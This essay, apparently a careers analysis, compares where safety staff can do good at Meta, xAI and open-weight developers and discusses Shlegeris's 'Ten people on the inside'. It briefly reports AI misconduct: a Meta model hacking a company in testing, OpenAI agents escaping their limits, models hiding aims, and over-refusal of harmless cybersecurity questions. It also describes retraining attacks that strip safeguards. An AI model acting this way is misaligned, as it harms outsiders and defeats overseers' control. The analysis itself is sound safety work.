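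Meta also disclosed this year that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that when Zuckerberg's essay came out, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, cited such incidents and asked why Meta thought anyone could control what it was building. Companies with more worried leaders had similar accidents, but Meta's still weakens the case for trusting each company to set its own pace, because a model can harm outsiders before it is released.

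### Who does safety work, and who can overrule them

There is no public figure for how many people do safety work at Meta. The company credits both Muse Spark reports to two teams, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and the other for AI security. The news aggregator PulseAugur shows 14 of the first report's authors before its list breaks off. That suggests more than a handful of people do safety work there, but some authors may have other main jobs, and some safety staff may not have worked on the report.

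They work in Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Zuckerberg created in June 2025 to unite the company's AI groups under Alexandr Wang. Nobody has published an account of which earlier safety staff stayed. LeCun left, and Longterm Wiki, a weak source, reports that former employees described Meta's research laboratory as "dying a slow death" while product development took priority. Some of the older work survived. The 2026 framework builds on the 2025 one, and Meta still uses LlamaFirewall, a tool from before the reorganisation that detects hidden instructions meant to hijack a model.

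Some of the leadership was new. Summer Yue, the contact for the first Muse Spark report, had been director of safety and standards at Scale AI, which Wang used to run, according to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta also hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a security startup, and part of their team in June 2026 to work on the security of AI agents.

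Under the framework, a Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments and reports to Wang, the chief AI officer. They assign each model a risk level together, and Wang must approve any launch. He must also make sure the director has enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work. This is a stronger written promise than most safety teams have, but Wang decides whether Meta has kept it, and he is also responsible for building the models. Meta is developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework anonymously, but the reports will go to Wang as well as the director and a separate governance team, which may make staff hesitate to report Wang himself.

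### Whether one more safety hire would help

Few people who worry about catastrophe will work under sceptical leaders, so one argument for doing so is that each of them counts for more. This argument applies only partly to Meta. Felix Binder, on its alignment team, studies how to shape a model's values early in training so that they last, and thinks about what people might owe to such models (MATS's *Felix Binder*). MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, lists his stream as "MSL Deep Alignment". A newcomer would have colleagues who take the subject seriously, which makes the job more pleasant but lowers *r* somewhat.

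A neglectful company may also have skipped easy measures that others already use. Meta's record supports this argument best. In April two rivals' models scored zero on Agentic Misalignment, which showed that a much better result than Meta's was achievable, and by July Meta's staff had nearly matched them. Whoever made that change may have done more in a few months than the tenth person working on the same problem at another company. But the easiest gains can be made only once, and by July Meta's model had caught up on several of these tests.

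A third reason is that someone has to be there when a warning appears. Meta's evaluators did publish embarrassing findings, including some from Apollo. Publishing them is useful even if it doesn't stop a launch, because other developers and governments can read them. Outsiders can also influence Meta. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers at the university and Scale AI developed.

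A safety team can do little if nobody senior supports it. Meta's leaders have given some support by paying for tests, hiring security experts and delaying a model, but they haven't shown support for a costly decision based on a danger they doubt.

Leaders who doubt catastrophic risk may also fund safety work only as a form of product quality. Zuckerberg wrote that "trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities" for distinguishing one model from another. Meta's *AI Research Scientist* advertisement, for a job on its safety alignment team, describes the work as supporting ambitious capabilities, keeping products safe for billions of users and making models follow company policy. Treating safety as product quality can protect a team's budget, because managers rarely cut something they think customers want. But it becomes a problem when customers can't see what is wrong.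 An agent that does its job well and hides other aims would look like an excellent product until it acted on those aims.

Finally, good safety work can give the company a better reputation than it deserves. Zuckerberg used the Muse delay and Meta's outside evaluators to argue against a coordinated slowdown. The staff who did that work may have made Meta's model safer, but they gave him an argument against restraint that would bind everyone. Platformer reports that Meta plans to spend $65 million on politics in 2026, partly to elect people who will allow new data centres. One more engineer adds very little to this problem, but a well-known researcher or a policy specialist who speaks for Meta in public could add more.

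### Work that doesn't need a convinced leader

Leaders who doubt catastrophic risk can still support misuse safeguards, because the harm would be visible and Meta could be blamed for it. A manager who thinks superintelligence is far away can still see why a chatbot shouldn't help someone poison a city. Meta has even accepted some inconvenience to its users. In April the faster version of its assistant refused 30.3% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, far more than the underlying model did. Sceptical leaders also have reason to support security work, since stolen weights and hijacked agents are ordinary business losses, and the Virtue AI hires suggest that Meta is willing to spend money on preventing them.

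Legal compliance depends even less on what Zuckerberg believes. If a law requires a risk report, a compliance officer can point to the penalty instead of persuading anyone that the risk is real. In its framework, Meta promises to give the authorities, where appropriate, summaries of the risk from models it uses internally. Someone who makes those summaries accurate could help regulators notice a danger that Meta's leaders have dismissed. How much that person could achieve would still depend on how strict the law is, and Meta is spending money to influence the people who write it.

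Alignment research at Meta can survive as long as it also improves products, as the work behind Muse Spark 1.1 presumably did. It is less secure when it needs years of computing power to study a problem that no current product has. A researcher who wants to do that kind of work should find out before joining whether Meta will let her publish.

Getting Meta to delay a launch over loss of control is the hardest task. Both Muse Spark reports rated that risk "moderate or lower", so neither tested Meta's willingness to wait. Zuckerberg gave safety and security as his reasons for the Muse delay, and didn't mention loss of control. An evaluator who found strong signs of loss of control would have to convince Wang, and probably Zuckerberg, using experiments that they could call artificial, as Meta did with Apollo's. She would have a better chance if she could also show that the same behaviour would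 harm customers or break the law. If the model behaved perfectly for customers and the law didn't cover the danger, she could rely only on the framework, and Wang would decide how to apply it.

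## xAI: a founder who warns of catastrophe and a thin safety team

If some safety work is harder at Meta because its leaders doubt catastrophic risk, the same work should be easier at xAI, whose founder fears catastrophe. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A year later, at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, though he thought a good outcome was more likely.

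When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything, whereas Altman's reply came with a pledge on outside evaluators.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). At the launch he argued that an AI built to be curious and seek the truth would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. Someone who believes this could fear AI and still see little use in the filters and refusals that other companies count as safety measures.

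### Grok's failures and the missing report

In February 2025, the standing instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone. In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed another unauthorised change. Requiring a second person to approve each change might have prevented both incidents.

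Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic posts that summer, and in July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and asked which tests the company had run, according to Fortune (2025). He also pointed out that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both men worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. xAI published one about six weeks after the release.

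The worst incident began in December 2025, when xAI built its image editor into X, Musk's social network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite two unnamed people who said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers about such images. The teams also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI.

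xAI at first replied only that "legacy media lies", and X then threatened to punish users who made illegal content, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that the company fixes any bug at once. X later blocked users from undressing real people in pictures, but only where the law forbids it.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over the images on 23 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*, SpaceX responded that it has zero tolerance for child exploitation and that automated filters now check requests and results. Virginia alleges that users can still bypass the filters, sometimes by following Grok's advice.

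The scandal over sexualised images is evidence of how xAI treats a warning when acting on it would drive users away, although such images are not a catastrophic risk. Two unnamed people told The Washington Post that Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent talking to Grok. Downloads of the app rose 72% in January as the scandal spread.

### A safety framework that lost its numbers

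xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and missed its own three-month deadline for a final version. In the one it released on 20 August, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

The second limit is very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The first is stricter, but it may not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban the account, so the true figure could be much lower.

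About six weeks later, the technology news site The Information published Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. If the headline is right, xAI soon broke even these limits.

xAI (2025) kept both numbers in a version of 30 December, which it wrote to comply with a new California law. xAI (2026) then dropped them from the version in force since 30 June. The text still mentions thresholds and levels of risk, but gives no figure for any of them and no longer names the tests. An evaluator can't easily show that a model has failed a standard whose value the company hasn't published.

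Other parts of the framework became stronger. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and requires evaluation before public release. It also accepts that frontier models can give real help to people planning cyberattacks. In 2025 it considered its models weaker than a human professional at such work and relied on training them to refuse. Its security plans now cover insiders and state-backed attackers, as well as the non-state thieves it named before.

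In both 2025 versions of its framework, xAI said employees could report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The 2026 version still lists employees among the people who may raise an alarm but leaves out that protection, which directly affects safety staff.

### How many people did this work, and who left

xAI's safety team was probably very small in 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues cite two unnamed people who said that, for most of the year, the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Virginia and Oregon give the same figure for xAI in their lawsuits, but they may have taken it from the newspaper. xAI began recruiting more safety staff after the image scandal, but there is no public figure for the team's size in late 2026.

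Three senior people announced their departures in early December 2025, just before the scandal. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, a weak source, identifies them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. None gave a reason. Mu's farewell post was warm and listed his team's achievements, including the first official framework, the first model cards (public reports on a model's abilities and tests) and several rounds of safety training.

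Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026 and thanked Musk publicly. By then half of the 12 founders had left, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* summarises a report by The Verge in which two unnamed former employees were far more critical. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said that xAI had no safety at all, that Musk regarded it as a form of censorship, and that people survived there by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants". The claim that xAI had no safety at all must be an exaggeration if the company was running the biology and chemistry filters it describes in its framework.

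Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and pointed to Tesla and SpaceX, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). Making every engineer responsible can work well when failures are obvious, such as a rocket explosion. It works less well for a danger that takes weeks of searching to notice. SpaceX is also a disputed example. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among its workers, though the company defends its record. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it evaluates models throughout development, publishes a model card for each frontier model and is hiring safety researchers.

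The most detailed account under a real name comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he claims that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present safety concerns to the company's leaders. He told New York City Council in October that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss had answered that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway (Kang 2026, *xAI Safety*). A SpaceX manager at the hearing said she did not know about the dismissal. Kim is suing for money and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, so he has an interest in how people see the case.

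Kim says Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba ignored those instructions, but The Verge's sources blamed Musk himself. Both accounts could be right if Musk wants Grok tested for weapons risks but dislikes limits on what it may say or draw. xAI's framework is consistent with this, since its most precise rules concern biology and chemistry.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 brought in more money and new managers. Musk said in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). In June an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, took over the team of several hundred people who help train Grok (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026)). The company's name changed to SpaceXAI after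 the purchase and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026). It's not clear which part of SpaceX the safety staff now belong to or who leads them.

### How likely xAI is to matter

xAI is behind. When Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 would fall short of Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model was already seven weeks old. One of The Verge's sources had described the company as stuck trying to catch up. Its most ambitious project, an agent called Macrohard that was meant to do any office job, reportedly stopped in March when its leader left, Fortune (2026) wrote. In late November thezvi suggested that SpaceX should probably give up and "serve the compute", which presumably means renting its computers to other developers.

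The company still has money and chips and can buy what it lacks. SpaceX paid $60 billion in August for Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. But *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since hired salespeople from Cursor and has also recruited members of SpaceX's AI computing team.

A rough guess for *p*, the chance that the outcome depends on xAI's systems, is 5%. This assumes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have an 80% chance of building the systems that matter most, and xAI, Meta, the Chinese developers and everyone else split the remaining 20% equally. Someone who gives more weight to computing power could reasonably say 10%.

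This guess is too low for misuse. A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough and will answer. A company with the fourth or fifth best model and the weakest filters could therefore pose the greatest risk of misuse. So xAI is a better place for someone who builds safeguards than for an alignment researcher whose work matters mainly if xAI takes the lead.

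### What a small team could put in place

If the two unnamed sources are right about the numbers, Mu's list is impressive, because a handful of people produced a framework, model cards and safety training at a company that had released a flagship model with no safety report. A few more people could probably run the same dangerous-capability tests before every release, keep the biology and chemistry filters up to date, and block any change to Grok's instructions that a second person hasn't approved.

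Some neglected jobs may be even simpler. Oregon alleges that xAI sent the national clearing house more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation, and that fewer than 13,500 were usable at first because the rest lacked basic details such as a location. If that is true, one competent engineer could have made tens of thousands of reports useful to the police. That work doesn't reduce catastrophic risk, but a company that overlooked it may also have overlooked easy gains elsewhere.

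A small team could not have stopped the image editor by itself. Offering it was a decision about growth, which X's larger safety teams apparently failed to change.

### Whether one persuaded founder is enough

At Google, a warning has to pass through several managers, while at xAI one man can approve a safeguard in an afternoon and cancel it the next week. To compare the effects of easy approval and easy cancellation, suppose that a proposed safeguard has a chance *s* of being adopted and, once adopted, a chance *q* of being cancelled at the end of each year. It will be in force for an average of *s*/*q* years in the long run, and for an average of *s*[1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²] of the first three years. This model is illustrative and isn't based on data.

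| | One founder decides | Several managers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption, *s* | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Yearly chance of cancellation, *q* | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average years in force, long run | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Average years in force, first three years | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The founder's company does much worse in the long run but better over three years, because safeguards that are easily adopted have less time to disappear over that shorter period. People who expect the greatest danger soon have less reason to worry about whether safeguards can be reversed. But the company loses its three-year advantage if its *s* is below about 0.39.

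Staff may be able to reach Musk, who was constantly at xAI's offices after May 2025 and sometimes slept there, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. But if Kim is telling the truth, his supervisor had already ignored what Musk wanted, and removed Kim before he could make his case to the leadership. In that case, a new hire would have to persuade her manager as well as Musk, which removes much of the benefit of having only one person to convince.

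The evidence on *q* is discouraging. According to former employees, xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but reversed this by the summer of 2025. It also removed its numerical safety limits within a year of publishing them. Musk can also reverse course toward more caution, and xAI tightened its image rules after the scandal, but only once regulators on several continents were involved.

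A candidate should give a leader's stated beliefs much less weight than the company's record. Musk warns of an AI catastrophe that Meta's leaders doubt, yet xAI lacks safeguards comparable to Meta's. Meta has published detailed test results, including embarrassing ones, and has promised its safety director enough staff and computing power.

A safeguards engineer with some savings and a tolerance for conflict could still do a lot of good at xAI. She should ask who would manage her, since Ba and the three safety leads have left, and whether she could block a release or only advise against it. She should start with work that is hard to undo, such as automatic checks before each release and tests that xAI needs to comply with California's law. Someone who needs several years of steady support for her research would take a much larger risk by joining.

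## Developers that release model weights

A safety hire at xAI would do well to start with pre-release checks, but one at a developer that publishes its model weights has to finish almost all her work before release, because afterwards anyone can copy the model and change it. Meta, Mistral and several leading Chinese companies publish the weights of at least some of their models, and OpenAI and Google have occasionally done so.

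### What changes once the weights are public

In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

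The developer also can't see what people do with the model, ban anyone from using it, or make them keep its filters switched on. Users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Most people lack the skill to do this, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that one expert team can publish an altered copy for everyone to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, and for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

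All this makes work before release more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault does one unit of harm a month, someone finds it two months after release, and people use the model for two years. A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix the fault at once, limiting the harm to 2 units. If the weights are public, the fault does 24 units of harm if nobody switches to a corrected version, and 13 if half the users switch as soon as it is found. An evaluator who finds the fault before release therefore prevents roughly six to twelve times as much harm when the weights are public.

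A safety researcher evaluating an open-weight model has to estimate the most dangerous thing a well-resourced user could turn it into, whereas for a closed model she can test the system that customers will use, with its filters and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed developers do.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

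One approach is to remove dangerous material before training, because a model can't easily reproduce knowledge it never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of all documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder version used a second, small model to identify flagged documents that were harmless and keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

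The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they had to rate each answer separately, but filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

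The filtered models also withstood deliberate attempts to undo the filtering, resisting up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary retraining, of the kind a well-meaning business might do, didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly eroded the safeguards added later. This is a large practical advantage because many people weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally.

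Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information it was given. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, did help. But all the defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined retraining with supplied information. They also tried teaching the models false biology, which had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

It's hard to say how well these results would carry over to a frontier model, which is far larger. A quiz about biology also measures only part of what someone would need to build a weapon. In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues found that filtering seems to work for whole areas of science but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

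Hacking knowledge is especially awkward to filter out of training data, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Hacking is also the most concrete danger from open models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 per attack. An engineer who joins an open-weight developer to filter data may therefore have a good method for biology but no proven one for hacking, which is the more immediate problem.

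### Hardening a model and testing the worst case

Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to alter. They often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, however, even the best defences last only several hundred steps when independent teams attack them. An attacker might overcome even a defence that lasted thousands of steps in minutes, for tens of dollars. Such defences may deter casual misuse, but nobody has shown that they would stop a determined group.

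The gap between claimed and independently tested resistance to tampering makes evaluation a promising job. *TamperBench* (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models to try to compare defences fairly. An evaluator who persuaded her company to use such a test before each release might stop it from relying on a safeguard that resists only the attacks its inventors tried.

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous it could become. The altered versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The test was sensible, but it could measure only the capabilities that OpenAI's staff were able to draw out of the model in 2025.

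Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded text models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI described testing a deliberately altered model. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 covered none of the five kinds of safeguard the researchers looked for. Companies may do safety work they don't report, so the survey is better evidence that they disclose little than that they neglect safeguards.

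### Deciding whether to release at all

A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models by the risk that would remain after someone had altered them. A developer could publish the safest models outright. It would release riskier ones in stages or only to approved users, and withhold any that crossed a red line, such as a serious ability to help with biological weapons.

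Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It first let approved security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then opened it to more people through an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The partners could therefore look for problems while Z.ai could still act on them. But the Firefox attacks suggest that the published model was still useful to criminals, and staged access could only delay their use of it.

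A candidate should ask whether the company has ever withheld a model's weights because of a test result. If publishing is central to its business, managers may see safety testing as a step on the way to release. Her work would then only delay a release by a few weeks. Each release may also look acceptable compared with the last one, even as the total risk grows.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta built its reputation among AI developers with its open Llama models, but kept the weights of Muse Spark closed in April 2026. On 10 August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under a licence that allows almost any use (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)). SiliconANGLE reported that this was Meta's first open model in more than a year. Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars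 Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

These changes make a safeguards job at Meta harder to value. An engineer who builds filters and monitors for a closed Muse model can improve them as long as people use it. The same filters protect an open model only where users choose to keep them. A candidate should find out which models her work would cover and whether Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark 1.2.

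Meta told Verdict and other outlets that it had assessed Glimmer specifically for open release under its safety framework. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks considered, and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. That rating deserves careful checking because Glimmer was trained partly on the outputs of Muse Spark, which Meta had rated high risk for such weapons before safeguards. Someone at Meta has to make sure that Glimmer didn't learn from the larger model what a filter would have removed from ordinary text. A skilled evaluator could make a real difference to this well-defined problem, even under leaders who doubt catastrophic risk.

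Zuckerberg has said that Meta's board will be able to define safety criteria for its models. If the board sets firm limits on what Meta may publish, release staff will be able to appeal to those limits as well as to the judgement of the executives who built the model.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

In the summer of 2026, Paris-based Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. A hospital or a school could use it to make any open model safer, but it offers no protection against people who don't want to be checked. Shieldstral shows that Mistral pays for some safety work, but it doesn't show whether the company's safety staff can delay the release of a flagship model.

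Z.ai has changed its safety practices the most. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described tests of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit. The model refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking tests on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Within a few months, it had released GLM-5.3 in stages and helped write a safety framework with Concordia AI.

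The framework lists three contributors from Z.ai (Wenbin Qiao, Xiaochen Wang and Chen Zhang) and five from Concordia AI. So at least a few people at Z.ai take the subject seriously, though the company could have many more safety staff or hardly any. The advice is for developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to anything, so a policy writer there would still have to turn it into binding company rules.

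DeepSeek submitted the methods behind its R1 model to peer review and published them in *Nature* in September 2025. Tse and colleagues consider this good practice. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a later model, V4-Pro, and found that it only occasionally refused hacking tasks. DeepSeek could easily improve the version it hosts by adding more refusals, but this would do little for the downloaded weights.

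Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Xiaomi, better known for its phones, are harder to judge as employers. Government tests measure what such models can do, but they reveal little about how many people tried to make the models safe or whether managers listened to those people. A candidate should ask both companies who tests altered versions of their models and who can stop a release.

### Nationality, language and law

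EU citizens can work for Mistral in France without a permit, while most other people need a visa. European law also gives safety staff there some support. If an open model is powerful enough to pose what the EU calls systemic risk, its developer has to evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft before release.

Foreigners need permission to work in mainland China, and someone who doesn't speak Mandarin would struggle to influence a release decision even if she could do the technical work in English. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts exports of American technology to the company. Americans, and anyone who has worked with controlled technology in the United States, should therefore take legal advice before accepting a job there. Working for a Chinese developer could also make it harder to get a security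 post at an American company later.

Chinese law may shape what a safety job at a Chinese developer involves. Graham Webster of Stanford told The Next Web that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A role with "safety" in its title might therefore consist largely of controlling what a model says about politics. A candidate who wants to work on biological or cyber risks should ask how much time she would spend on them.

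The comparison with American companies may not matter to a Chinese researcher who can't get a visa or a security-sensitive job in the United States. Z.ai or DeepSeek might be the most important developer she could join, and she would understand the language and politics far better than a foreign hire. Some people who can't join a Chinese developer could still influence one from outside, as Concordia AI's staff did by writing the framework with Z.ai.

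### How much the lag and the copies matter

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap looks wider in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch estimated six to seven months in October. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models.

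If these gaps persist, a new danger will probably appear first inside a closed company. Its staff will be the first who can study it, and defenders will have some months to prepare. For someone who mainly fears losing control of the most advanced AI, this lowers *p*, the chance that the outcome depends on the employer's systems. But an open-weight developer may be the first to make the same ability available without enforceable safeguards, so a four-month lag gives someone concerned about misuse a much weaker reason to avoid working there.

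Tse and colleagues don't include loss of control among the risks they think open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. That seems too relaxed. When OpenAI's agents escaped their limits in September, the company could stop the training run and pause the use of its most capable models. Z.ai couldn't do that if thousands of people were running a model with the same tendencies on their own machines. An alignment researcher who corrects such a tendency before release could do a lot of good, though a user might later train it back in.

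The argument for joining is that a fix made before release reaches every downstream copy, and that few people work on such fixes. The first point is most convincing for honest users, who will usually keep a good safeguard if it survives ordinary retraining. It is weaker for criminals, because they can choose another model. DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5 (February 2026) were within 1.8 points of one another on Epoch's general capability index. Epoch equates 8 points with about four months of progress, so the gap was less than one month. If only Moonshot had filtered its data, a criminal could have used one of the other two models and lost very little capability.

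Filtering at one company therefore achieves much more if its rivals copy it. In the formula, most of the benefit comes through *e*, the safety gained when others adopt the work, so a candidate should insist on being allowed to publish her methods. She has a good chance of being the first to try those methods because so few developers report doing this work. But Casper and colleagues warn that companies currently have little commercial reason to pay for the work.

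Open weights also help safety researchers outside the industry. Some research on how models reason requires direct access to the weights, and AISI uses open models for some of its work. DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders study a model close to the frontier. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI doubts that such uses make up for the danger, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal gang can.

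One more safety hire is responsible for little of this benefit, since the company would usually have published the weights without her. She could add to it by getting the company to release its test results and training details, or to promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith, which some major open-weight developers still don't do.

Because the weights are public, many researchers don't need to join the company. Someone who studies how models work internally can download GLM-5.3 and work on it at a university, with more freedom to publish and without contributing to the company's race against other developers. She can't change what the next model learns or whether the company releases it, so joining makes sense for jobs that influence either.

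## Joining a small safety team or a large one

Few people at open-weight developers work on making models safe before release, and xAI's safety team was tiny in 2025. One more person on such a team could make a big difference because so much work is still undone. But a tiny team may also lack the staff, computing power and influence to get anything done, in which case one more person changes little.

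### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to limit the harm from AI systems that disobey their developers. In January 2025 he wrote *Ten people on the inside*, about what a few worried employees could do at a company that mostly ignores the danger.

Shlegeris grades developers by how much care they take over misaligned AI. The most careful developer would meet a full safety standard, which he takes to mean a chance below 1% that its AIs escape in the first year of use, and below 5% if a model is trying hard to get around the safeguards. He expects competition to keep companies from committing to this standard. A rushed but reasonable developer would like to be careful but has too little time. A rushed and unreasonable one is bad at safety measures and won't put much effort into them. The least careful is a developer in a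 war for survival, which sees losing to its own AI as no worse than losing to the enemy.

The ten people work for the rushed and unreasonable developer. The company sometimes talks about risk from AGI, but it doesn't take seriously the possibility that its models will pursue their own aims. Like many startups, it lets staff do things without much permission. The ten have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

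Their measures must therefore use little computing power. They must also be easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will undo a safeguard that slows other people's work. A measure can be complicated if only the team has to deal with the complexity. Within these limits, the ten can collect evidence of danger to persuade their managers, make it less likely that a model escapes or does other serious damage, and try to produce a model that people could trust to take over some of the work.

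Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the company's risk substantially. Many more worried people outside the company could help by designing methods that need few resources. If several companies are about equally strong, he wants the ten to concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company, since people elsewhere can do the public research. In the formula, someone on a small team should try to increase *r*, the reduction in risk at her own company, and leave most of *e* to others.

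A reader asked whether this meant that fewer safety staff should resign. Shlegeris replied that most of the people he knew who had left found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. He usually advises such people against leaving if the company has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. Another commenter objected that people who leave have inside knowledge of whether their work was having any effect, so their decision to leave is some evidence that it wasn't.

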